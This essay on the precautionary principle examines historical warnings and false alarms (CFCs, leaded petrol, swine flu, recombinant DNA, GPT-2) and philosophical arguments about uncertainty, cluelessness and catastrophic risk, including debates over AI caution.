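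The early warning about ozone also helped slow global warming, because the CFCs that governments cut to protect the ozone layer are powerful greenhouse gases. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) notes that another scientist, Ramanathan, warned of this greenhouse effect in 1975.

Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system, so people could warn about leaded petrol without any new discoveries in chemistry. American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly, and the next year several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. At a one-day government hearing in 1925, many experts warned that leaded petrol would harm the public too. One of them, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone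 would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

A government committee examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for banning leaded fuel. It cautioned that the results might be different if many more people used the fuel for longer. But according to the European Environment Agency, almost nobody outside the industry studied its effects for several decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. When governments phased out the fuel, lead levels in children's blood fell quickly.

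Leaded petrol is a particularly bad failure because an alternative existed in 1925, an alcohol additive that experts judged to be equally effective and cleaner. Neither the companies nor the people who warned about lead knew how much of it would reach the average child, but the companies could have avoided the question fairly cheaply by using alcohol.

### The search for false alarms

Critics of precaution argue that regulators who act before the evidence is in will often restrict things that turn out to be harmless. While preparing the 2001 volume, the agency's editors invited industry representatives to send in examples of this, but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly, looking through the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing people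 in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few works.

They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have taken action against the suspected risk, such as a ban or a compulsory label, and not just ordered more research. Later evidence also had to show, with a confidence of at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. This is how they classified the 88 cases:

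| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1977, American regulators required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not do this in people. Regulators had also stopped approving irradiated food in the late 1960s after studies found that it harmed animals, but a World Health Organization review in 1981 found it safe. The other two false alarms were about diseases, not new technologies. They concerned swine flu and a blight that American officials expected to ruin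 the 1971 corn harvest.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between", but their study can't support that. They started with cases that critics had listed as false alarms, rather than with all the precautions that regulators had taken, so the four false alarms they found among 88 cases don't give the rate at which precautions turn out to be unnecessary. The study does show that the critics' lists were unreliable, since they included ozone depletion and even the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

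The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because proving that something is harmless is difficult. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A safe product could therefore remain "unsettled" forever. If half of the 32 unsettled cases are harmless, and regulators acted on them, the number of false alarms rises from 4 to 20.

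Leaving out alarms that regulators ignored makes sense when measuring how well they regulate, but not when measuring how often warnings are right. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism, but large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm, because no health agency restricted the vaccine, but it frightened many British parents into refusing it. Some of the other ten alarms that regulators ignored were justified, such as the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

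Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling very uncertain risks "real", and for sometimes treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by those standards. One of the 28 real risks in the 2013 list is monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe.

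Even when a risk is real, regulators can overreact to it. A critic writing for Cambridge Network gave the example of old ceiling coatings that contain very little asbestos. Householders who replace them must dispose of them in the same way as dangerous asbestos. Hansen and Tickner's definition doesn't count this as a false alarm, because asbestos causes cancer.

### What the swine flu alarm cost

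The 1976 swine flu scare is the false alarm whose harms are best documented. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and government scientists believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country.

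The swine flu epidemic never came. Officials stopped the vaccination programme in December because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then, about 40 million of the 200 million Americans had been vaccinated, and officials had received reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths. It had struck about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

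Hansen and Tickner report that the federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits cost roughly another $100 million, bringing the total to about $224 million, in addition to the deaths and injuries.

The flu pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar financial loss, Ford's vaccination programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 11%. Ford's advisers could reasonably think the chance was higher, given what they believed about flu.

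They may still have chosen the wrong precaution. One member of the vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. Some officials thought distributing the vaccine would take too long if they waited until then. But if they had waited, hardly anyone would have been vaccinated, and most of the injuries and lawsuits would not have happened.

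The false alarm did lead to a national disease surveillance system and to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome. Hansen and Tickner point to benefits like these when they argue that mistaken precautions can stimulate innovation. They can, but the government could have paid for the surveillance system and the research without vaccinating 40 million people.

### Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and GPT-2

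When a feared disaster doesn't happen, it may never have been likely, precautions may have prevented it, or it may still be coming. We can sometimes find out which by testing whether the feared mechanism works or by looking at what happened after people stopped taking the precautions.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In 1974, he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause some of the riskiest work. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume it.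 They agreed that potentially more dangerous experiments should have stronger safeguards. For some experiments, this meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. American health authorities issued rules along these lines in 1976.

No epidemic followed, and we can be fairly sure the rules are not the main reason. In the late 1970s, government researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The authorities then relaxed the rules. For decades, thousands of laboratories have done similar experiments with ordinary precautions and no such outbreak, so most of this work was probably never very dangerous.

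Berg could not have known that in 1974. The pause lasted only about seven months, and the technology still developed quickly, with bacteria making human insulin by 1978. But the Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so this good outcome is no evidence that people won't deliberately misuse genetic engineering.

The fear of self-replicating nanotechnology is harder to judge. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might get out of control and consume all life on Earth, a scenario known as "grey goo". Nobody has built such a machine, so precautions can't have prevented the disaster, and the fact that it hasn't happened is very little evidence that the machines would be safe.

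People now worry less about grey goo mainly because of arguments about whether anyone could or would build it. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines could never assemble things atom by atom in the way Drexler imagined. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so nobody would have a practical reason to build such machines. This makes an accident less likely, though someone might still build them on purpose. So far the danger has not arrived, and it may never do so.

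OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others, so it released only a small version at first. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

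OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably did little to prevent harm. Two researchers released their own copy of it in August 2019, and anyone has been able to download the original since that November, with no sign of a disaster. GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and its writing often became incoherent.

OpenAI was right, however, about what people would try to do with such models. People now use much better ones to write phishing emails, fill fake news sites and run covert propaganda campaigns. It is hard to know how much difference this has made, because spammers and propagandists were already quite effective without them. OpenAI was wrong if it thought GPT-2 itself would cause serious trouble, but the warning was just early if it meant that people should start preparing for better models.

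### Whether false alarms discredit the next warning

People may stop listening to warnings after enough false alarms. The briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) reports that weather agencies have long worried about this, and recommends that they include the uncertainty in every warning and explain why a false alarm happened. But even if people would ignore the next warning, that doesn't mean they would be right to.

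Critics of AI safety sometimes argue that people worried about earlier AI systems, those systems turned out to be safe, and so there is no need to listen to the same people when they worry about the next one. Alexander replied in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and then at 500 mg. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

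Alexander's point is that the doctor never made a failed prediction. She said that each dose *might* be dangerous, which is compatible with most of them being safe. How much trust she should lose depends on how likely she said the harm was. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that a warner is right and that there is no danger at all. The table gives the probability that the warner is right after a number of steps have gone safely:

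| Warner's estimate of the risk at each step | After 3 safe steps | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% | 35% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

After three safe steps, someone who put the risk of each step at 2% has lost hardly any credibility, while someone who put it at 50% has lost most of theirs. Even the person who said 2% should lose some trust if nothing happens for long enough.

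These figures assume that every step is equally risky. Alexander argues that we should treat a danger differently if it grows with each step, as it does with the dose of a drug. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a drug is harmless at any dose up to ten pills, and a 50% chance that there is a deadly dose somewhere from one to ten pills, with each number equally likely. A patient tries one pill, waits until it has left his body, tries two, and so on. The first dose has a 5% chance of killing him. After nine safe doses, the chance that the drug is deadly within this range has fallen from 50% to 9%. But if it is deadly, ten pills must be the deadly dose, so the chance that the next dose kills him has risen from 5% to 9%. He is therefore right to worry more about the next dose even though he has reason to worry less about the drug in general.

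This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a series of safe steps proves the next one safe, but it works only if the danger increases. Alexander thinks it does with AI. He says it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500, so the question is when it will be able to. Critics can accept this and still deny that the risk of a catastrophe must keep rising. People may get better at controlling AI as it becomes more powerful, whereas the patient's body doesn't learn to tolerate the drug. Airliners have become much bigger and faster over the past century, but flying has become safer, largely because investigators studied the crashes. Cowen similarly argues that AI can be made safe through use, but his argument holds only while the mistakes are survivable.

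Alexander also describes a kind of warning that should lose credibility. His character Penny Panic says before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. They win several times, and democracy survives. Nothing makes the end of democracy more likely with each election, so if Penny says she is nearly certain, people should soon stop believing her. If she had said the chance was 2% per term, a few uneventful terms would be little evidence against her.

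It also matters why the harm didn't happen. If a town builds a flood wall and then stays dry during a storm, that doesn't show that the engineer who recommended the wall was wrong. But people who issue warnings can't take credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. They should be able to point to places that took no precautions and fared worse, or explain how the precautions worked. Biologists studied the risks of recombinant DNA and found them much smaller than they had feared, so they were right to worry less about similar experiments.

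A failed warning is most relevant to a new one when both depend on the same reasoning. If someone was sure in 2019 that GPT-2 would flood the internet with convincing lies within a year, we should be more sceptical when they make a similar prediction about a new language model. The swine flu alarm is almost no reason to doubt them, because different people raised it, using different evidence, about a virus. Anyone who groups all such warnings as "technology panics" has to explain why they leave out the warnings about CFCs and leaded petrol, which were correct.

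People who warn about a technology are easier to judge if they say how likely they think the harm is, when they expect it to appear, and what would change their minds. Someone who says only that a technology "could be dangerous" can never be proved wrong, but also gives others little reason to listen.

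## Whether unknown benefits cancel unknown harms

A more careful version of the unpredictability objection is that the possible harms of a new technology should carry no weight, because nobody can tell whether it will start a war or prevent one, or cause a disease or cure one. This version doesn't depend on claiming that the technology is safe. Cowen comes close to this argument in Marginal Revolution when he writes that every possible future is distant, and that putting an AI catastrophe on a par with the others "simply should not impress you very much."

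### Mere possibility arguments

Hansson uses the term *mere possibility argument* for any argument that concludes what we should do solely from the fact that something could happen. In the negative form, someone argues that nobody should develop nanotechnology because it could lead to devices for controlling people's minds, which should not exist. In the positive form, someone argues that we should develop nanotechnology because it could lead to devices that clear blocked arteries, which we should have.

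Some of these arguments are good enough to act on. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. Hansson is much less impressed by the argument that researchers should stop developing tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ because the devices might turn out to be toxic after years of use. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, whereas the visitor would gain only a moment's amusement.

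The warning about the pistol also relies on more knowledge than Hansson suggests. We would ignore the same warning about a banana, but we heed it about a pistol because we know that pistols fire bullets and that people have been killed by guns they were sure were empty.

Hansson mainly objects that anyone can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost anything we do could cause a quarrel that grows into a war, and so could doing nothing. Since we can't heed every such possibility, we tend to heed the ones that somebody has mentioned or that support what we already think. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson adds that the selection is especially likely to be biased when only one side has rich or passionate supporters.

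Evidence can sometimes resolve the problem. In another of Hansson's examples, a smoker hears that cigarettes can kill him and replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. His friend answers that the dangers of those foods are quite uncertain, while smoking kills about half of smokers early. This answer relies on a probability rather than a mere possibility, but there may be no such figure for a technology that nobody has built yet.

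### Hansson's two tests

Hansson proposes two tests for arguments based on mere possibility. In the *test of alternative effects*, we ask whether the same technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Brain implants might allow someone to control another person's behaviour, but they might also help disabled people move and feel their limbs again.

His other example is flying robots the size of insects. Armies might use them to attack each other, but they might equally use them to gather intelligence, and countries that know more about each other may be less likely to go to war. A critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, but robots that can spy on anyone would also make it much harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't try to settle the matter. He thinks the test is useful because it makes people examine their assumptions.

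Hansson notes in a footnote that if the possible good and the possible harm are equally important, the test defeats the argument against the technology without providing one in favour of it. Someone who shows that the unknowns balance has therefore answered one objection but still needs a reason to go ahead.

The test also treats a technology as something to accept or reject as a whole. Implants that restore movement and implants that control behaviour could both exist, and the benefits of the first would not make up for the harm to a victim of the second. The possible medical benefits are a good reason not to ban all brain implants, but they do not justify allowing secret ones. Unknown benefits can therefore offset unknown harms when the choice is all or nothing, but they do not weaken the case for a narrower precaution.

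The *test of alternative causes* is to ask whether the feared effect is just as plausible without the technology. Some critics of nanotechnology warned of a "nano divide" between people who have access to it and people who don't. But rich and poor countries already have unequal access to sanitation, food technology and medicine, and any other useful technology, including whatever governments funded instead, would probably create a similar divide. So the divide is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

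Enthusiasts can fail this test too. Nanotechnology might give us a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology. Hansson thinks that unless someone can outline how nanotechnology would do it, the hope of cheap fresh water supports research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

In 2011, he made the two tests part of a five-step procedure:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
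2. Use science to make the possibilities more specific or to refute them.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Look for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect.

At the fourth step, Hansson looks for three signs that an effect would be serious: it would be new, have no limits in space or time, and interfere with a complex system. CFCs had all three, since they were new chemicals that spread around the world, lasted for decades and damaged the ozone layer.

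Polywater would have had these marks too. In 1969, some people feared that this supposed form of water would convert ordinary water into more of itself until it had replaced all the water on Earth and killed everything. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. Because the marks only help us judge how bad something would be if it were real, there is good reason to do the scientific work first, as Hansson does.

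### Testing the hoped-for benefits

Cowen's forecast that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad should have to pass the same tests. He says AI could help us deal with other existential risks, but it could also make some of them worse, for example by helping people develop biological weapons. He also hopes AI will prolong American hegemony a little, but cheap AI might instead help America's rivals catch up. Anyone who gives no weight to mere possibilities of harm should also give none to these possible benefits.

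Cowen's appeal to history is a better argument. He says that anyone redoing world history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat", despite the wars and dictators that came after it. It's reasonable to give this generalisation from experience some weight. But anyone who uses the record of past technologies to predict that AI will be good on the whole has given up the claim that nobody can predict its long-term effects. People worried about AI may then use evidence too, and the two sides have to compare their evidence.

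### Whether upheaval is coming anyway

Cowen expects some readers to ask whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that "ongoing stasis" is not an option. By stasis he means the world most living Americans grew up in, with American hegemony, relative physical safety and no truly radical technological change. He thinks this world will soon end whatever anyone does about AI, so we should ask whether we will at least gain something from the change.

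This argument appeals to other causes of upheaval. If great upheaval is just as likely without AI, the prospect of upheaval is no reason to avoid AI. That would be a fair reply to someone who opposes AI because they like their life as it is, if Cowen is right about what is coming. He says American hegemony might unravel soon, depending on Ukraine and Taiwan, and those conflicts don't depend on AI. But his main reason for expecting radical technological change is AI itself. The only other source he names is biomedicine, which he says only "might" be transformational too. So when he says such change will come anyway, he is mostly assuming that somebody will build AI.

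His argument is a much weaker reply to someone who fears that AI will kill everyone. Hansson's test allows a different disaster to take the place of the feared one if it is at least as plausible and at least as important to avoid. A nuclear war over Taiwan might qualify. But building AI wouldn't remove the danger of war, so people would face both dangers.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from other causes, and AI adds a separate 5% chance. The total is then 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%. To bring it back to 10%, AI would have to cut the risk from other causes nearly in half, to about 5.3%. These numbers are invented, and AI might do that. But Cowen would have to argue that it will, and the fact that the world is already dangerous doesn't show this.

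He also compares going ahead with standing still, but many people who worry about AI want to go ahead more slowly or with more safeguards. If a volcano is about to erupt, everyone on the island may have to leave by plane, but they can still ask a mechanic to check the engines first if there is time.

### Cluelessness

Moral philosophers have a similar problem with ordinary actions. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of a doctor who saved a pregnant woman's life centuries ago. Saving her seems clearly good, but she turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. The philosopher James Lenman argued that *consequentialism*, the view that consequences determine whether an act is right, fails as a moral theory because nobody can predict the long-term consequences of what they do.

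Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that even everyday acts have effects we can't predict. If you help an old lady across the road, you both arrive everywhere slightly later that day, and so do some of the people you meet. A few of them were going to conceive a child that evening, and a delay of seconds is almost certain to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who affects other people in the same way. Greaves argues that the number of people whose existence depends on the original act is more likely to grow with each generation than to fade like ripples on a pond, as earlier philosophers had hoped an action's effects would.

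Good and bad effects don't cancel out just because there are many of them. If you toss a coin 100 times, the numbers of heads and tails will differ by about 8 on average. If you toss it 10,000 times, they will differ by about 80. The difference grows with the number of tosses, even though it shrinks as a share of them. In the same way, the good and bad effects of helping the old lady will probably differ by far more than the value of getting her across the road.

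The unknown effects can still cancel in *expectation*, that is, when we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Helping her might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and you have no more reason to expect it from one than from the other. The two possibilities therefore don't affect which option is better in expectation, and you can decide based on what you do know, which is that she wants to cross. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* similarly argues that the possibility of a child becoming the ancestor of a future Hitler is no reason to let the child die, unless a future Hitler is more likely if you save the child.

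Lenman rejects this reasoning because it depends on the principle of indifference, which leads to contradictions when people apply it to everything. Greaves thinks the principle is much less troublesome here than Lenman supposes. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) grants that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that nobody can make practical decisions without it. If so, giving it up would undermine all practical reasoning, not just consequentialism.

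The careful version of the unpredictability objection is therefore right about some fears. If someone worries that AI will do harm in a way nobody can imagine, we can reply that it may also do good in a way nobody can imagine. Unless we have reason to expect one more than the other, neither should affect what we do.

### When the unknowns stop balancing

Unknown benefits and harms cancel only while we have no more reason to expect harm from one choice than from the other. Suppose a town is choosing between two new linings for its water pipes, and either could have effects nobody has thought of. The council ignores those effects and plans to buy the cheaper lining. Then a chemist points out that the cheaper lining contains lead, which dissolves in acidic water, and that the town's water is slightly acidic. She doesn't know how much lead will dissolve or whether it will hurt anyone.

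Suppose each lining has a 2% chance of saving 100 lives in some unknown way and a 2% chance of causing 100 deaths in some unknown way. These cancel, so the expected effect is zero. If the lead in the cheaper lining adds a 1% chance of causing 100 deaths, that lining's expected effect becomes the loss of one life. The lead is less likely to matter than either unknown effect, but it counts because it makes one choice worse than the other. Greaves similarly treats even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable if our choice clearly changes its probability.

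A councillor who answers the chemist by saying that anything could happen has not addressed her point. He could reasonably answer that the town already treats its water to make it less acidic, or that the cheaper lining also keeps out a dangerous germ, because he would then be giving specific information about the linings, as she did.

Hansson dismisses the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because nobody has found a plausible mechanism. It remains possible in the same sense that skipping ropes or strawberry ice cream could cause autism, or that the vaccine could protect against it. For the vaccine, scientists also had large studies that found no link. With a new technology, we often have only the lack of a known mechanism, which is less reassuring, as the ozone hole showed.

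In most arguments about powerful technologies, people have specific reasons on both sides. AI that finds software flaws, for example, helps both engineers and criminals. Greaves calls cases like this *complex* cluelessness, and says that nobody thinks the principle of indifference applies to them. We have several conflicting reasons to expect one result or the other, rather than none, and don't know how to weigh them.

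When reasons conflict in this way, the choice isn't a tie. If two options were equally good, a £10 discount on one would settle the choice, but £10 wouldn't settle whether to release a powerful AI system. *Bracketing Cluelessness* therefore models such choices with imprecise probabilities, on which two options can fail to be equally good without either being better. On that view, people who can't weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers haven't found that the two cancel out, and learning more about either could still change what they should do.

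### Whether speculation wastes attention

Even if a possible harm passes Hansson's tests, thinking about it takes time that people could use for something else. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) complained that people who write about the ethics of technology often start with an "if" and then draw conclusions as though it were already true. One of his examples starts with the true statement that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality was tantamount to murder. The argument then concludes that anyone who doubts that research will bring immortality is complicit in murder, so a remote possibility becomes a reason to fund research today.

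Nordmann found the same habit in the notes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using only their brain activity. The devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40. According to the notes, at a similar rate of progress they might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that nobody had shown that the trend would continue, or that it led towards communicating thoughts at all.

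He regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people waste on implausible futures. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, he says, they paid too little attention to deep brain stimulation, which already helped patients with tremors or severe depression and could alter their moods at the flick of a switch. He prefers how people responded to global warming, when they first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, instead of asking for an ethics of life under water.

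Nordmann criticises both enthusiasts and alarmists, so he avoids the mistake of applying unpredictability only to harms. But one of his targets was a 2006 essay in which Bostrom argued that we should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann treated this as a typical demand for attention to something incredible. That possibility looks much less incredible now, and starting to think about it in 2006 would not have been a waste of time. His examples of immortality and mind-reading still seem like better examples of the incredible.

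In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that some speculative possibilities would be very good or very bad, and that we have to think about them to pursue the good ones and avoid the bad ones. If ethicists wait until a problem arises, scientists have to choose their direction without ethical guidance. She thought that attention should depend on the stakes as well as the likelihood. For example, if a child is trapped in a cave, we send rescuers even when they will probably fail.

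In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones answer that there are infinitely many possibilities and few ethicists. If several children are trapped in different caves and there aren't enough rescuers, the rescuers should go first where they are most likely to succeed. That is right if everything else is equal. But if one cave holds a single child with a 50% chance of rescue and another holds ten with a 20% chance each, the rescuers would save an average of 0.5 children in the first and two in the second. So Roache is right that likelihood alone can't determine the order.

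King and colleagues have a better reply to another of Roache's examples. She said that bacteria might one day resist every antibiotic, and that this was worth preparing for even though it was not yet a problem. They point out that resistant bacteria were already killing people, so research on new treatments would help both present and future patients. They accept that it would have been right to prepare in any case. They allow ethicists to consider speculative possibilities but want them to weigh these against present problems and favor the present ones.

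Roache also mentioned a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, brought by plaintiffs who feared it would destroy the Earth. King and colleagues reply that the lawsuit shows that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, not that they were right to. Hansson adds that the cosmic-ray argument about the Brookhaven accelerator also answers this fear. But somebody had to think about the danger to find that answer. Checking whether a fear is worth taking seriously requires some attention, though usually much less than building a field of ethics around it.

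In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Seth Lazar says that concern about future AI need not take attention away from present harms, and that whether it does is an empirical question. As an example of useful foresight, he cites researchers' early warnings that decision-making algorithms would discriminate against minorities. He says the harm has been smaller than many feared because people acted on those warnings. He may be right, but anyone whose warning didn't come true could say the same, and he doesn't compare places that acted on the warnings with places that ignored them.

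Lazar tries to limit speculation with what he calls the *technological horizon*. He wants ethicists to consider plausible extensions of existing AI systems, in a world with roughly today's companies, laws and governments, and to identify particular hazards and opportunities without predicting how everything will turn out. For instance, if a few large companies already control the main online platforms, AI agents that act for users could give those companies even more power. This prediction is conditional, but it involves a mechanism that people can check and try to change. Lazar thinks that even AI able to transform every part of society is probably within the horizon, because developers are likely to build it from systems like today's. He accepts that reasonable experts disagree, and says that if they are right, studying the ethics of such AI now is neither feasible nor urgent.

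## Whether uncertainty is a reason for caution

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that we should be careful with a technology because nobody knows what it will do. Most parents would treat an unlabelled bottle under the sink this way. Ignorance alone justifies neither caution nor confidence. But being less sure sometimes gives us more reason for care, and we can often tell when it does without knowing exactly how likely the harm is.

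### Damage that grows faster than its cause

A car that hits a wall at 60 miles an hour has four times as much energy as it would at 30. Suppose the damage from some other accident is likewise the square of its severity. If we are sure the severity will be 3, the damage will be 9. If the severity is equally likely to be 1 or 5, its average is still 3, but the damage will be either 1 or 25, which averages 13. The uncertainty raises the expected damage, so it's worth paying more to prevent the accident.

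If damage accelerates as its cause grows, then a wider spread in the cause's possible sizes raises the average damage, even when the average size stays the same. This follows from Jensen's inequality.

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, simulated the effect of greater uncertainty about how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They kept the average warming at 3°C and raised the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 0.5 to 2.5 degrees. With damage set to the square of the warming, the average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83. The chance of more than 5 degrees of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%, but the chance of less than 2 degrees also rose, from about 1% to 42.5%. Someone who stresses the uncertainty can therefore be right that warming may well be mild, even though the uncertainty raises the expected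 damage.

They found a similar effect with sea walls. If a town is sure the sea will rise by half a metre, it can keep its flood risk the same by raising its walls by the same amount. If half a metre is only the average forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, it has to raise them by about a metre.

The climate scientist Curry (2012) published an objection to this kind of argument, which is that the risk is the same however certain anyone is. On this view, saying that uncertainty increases risk is like saying that a gambler could roll a six by being confident enough. The objection is right about the sea, which will rise by the same amount whatever people believe. But the town has to choose the height of its walls before it knows how far the sea will rise, and the best height depends on what it knows when it chooses.

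A more serious limitation is that the average has to stay the same. Someone who loses faith in a forecast may lower their average as well as widen their range. If they were sure the severity would be 3 and now think it is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the expected damage falls from 9 to 8. Climate scientists can reasonably hold their average steady because several kinds of evidence point to about 3 degrees, but there is often no such figure for a technology nobody has built.

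The argument for caution also requires damage to keep accelerating as severity rises, and damage sometimes levels off. Once a fire has destroyed a house, a hotter fire does little further harm. If damage is the square root of severity, a certain severity of 3 causes damage of 1.73, while an even chance of 1 or 5 causes an average of 1.62. Benefits can accelerate too. An investor may prefer twenty risky companies to twenty safe ones because a single great success can pay for nineteen failures. If a technology's benefits grow faster than its power, the same inequality makes uncertainty about its power a reason to go ahead.

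### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Suppose the possible disasters from a technology form a series in which each is twice as bad as the one before. If each is a third as likely as the one before, the worse ones add less and less to the expected loss, and we can safely ignore those beyond some point. But if each is half as likely, every disaster adds the same amount, and the expected loss grows without limit as we include more of them. Statisticians call a distribution *fat-tailed* when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

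Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that we can face something like this endless series even when we have a lot of data. We estimate how variable something is from a limited number of past observations, few of which are extreme, so we can't be certain of the estimate. Allowing for this doubt makes the tail fatter. In his model, the probability of a disaster falls fairly slowly as the disasters get bigger, while the value of a little extra income to the people living through them rises much faster. The result, which he called the *dismal theorem*, is that society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount now to have slightly more in the future.

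Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He removed it by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption, which he linked to how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. But the answer then depends on that level, and nobody knows how to set it for the collapse of a civilisation. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

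His fellow economist Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied mainly that the theorem requires very strong assumptions. One is that having nothing to consume is infinitely bad. If that were true, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth, and no society would do that. Nordhaus also examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but the worst were rare enough that the theorem would apply only if people were much more averse to risk than they usually seem to be.

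He also pointed out that the model contains no policies. If nobody could stop the largest asteroids, they would give us no reason to prefer one asteroid policy to another, however much damage they would do. This is his most useful objection for arguments about technology, because it means that a possible catastrophe should affect a decision only if the decision changes its probability or severity. His historical evidence is less convincing. Those 188 countries had wars and depressions, but none had the kind of disaster that worried Weitzman, which would be worse than anything on record.

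Nordhaus still thought people should take extreme outcomes seriously. He imagined planners deciding how far to keep buildings from a fault line. If they consider only the earthquakes they expect once a century, they might choose 100 metres. As they consider rarer earthquakes, the best distance may increase and then level off, so rare earthquakes matter but the planners can still settle on a distance. The distance would keep increasing forever only in the dismal case, and he concluded that nobody had yet found a real example of that.

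### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area, for example by damming a valley, when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. People can still dam the valley later if they wait, but they can't restore it once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher showed that if we may learn more later, we should count the loss of that choice against building now. The gain from keeping a choice open is its *option value*.

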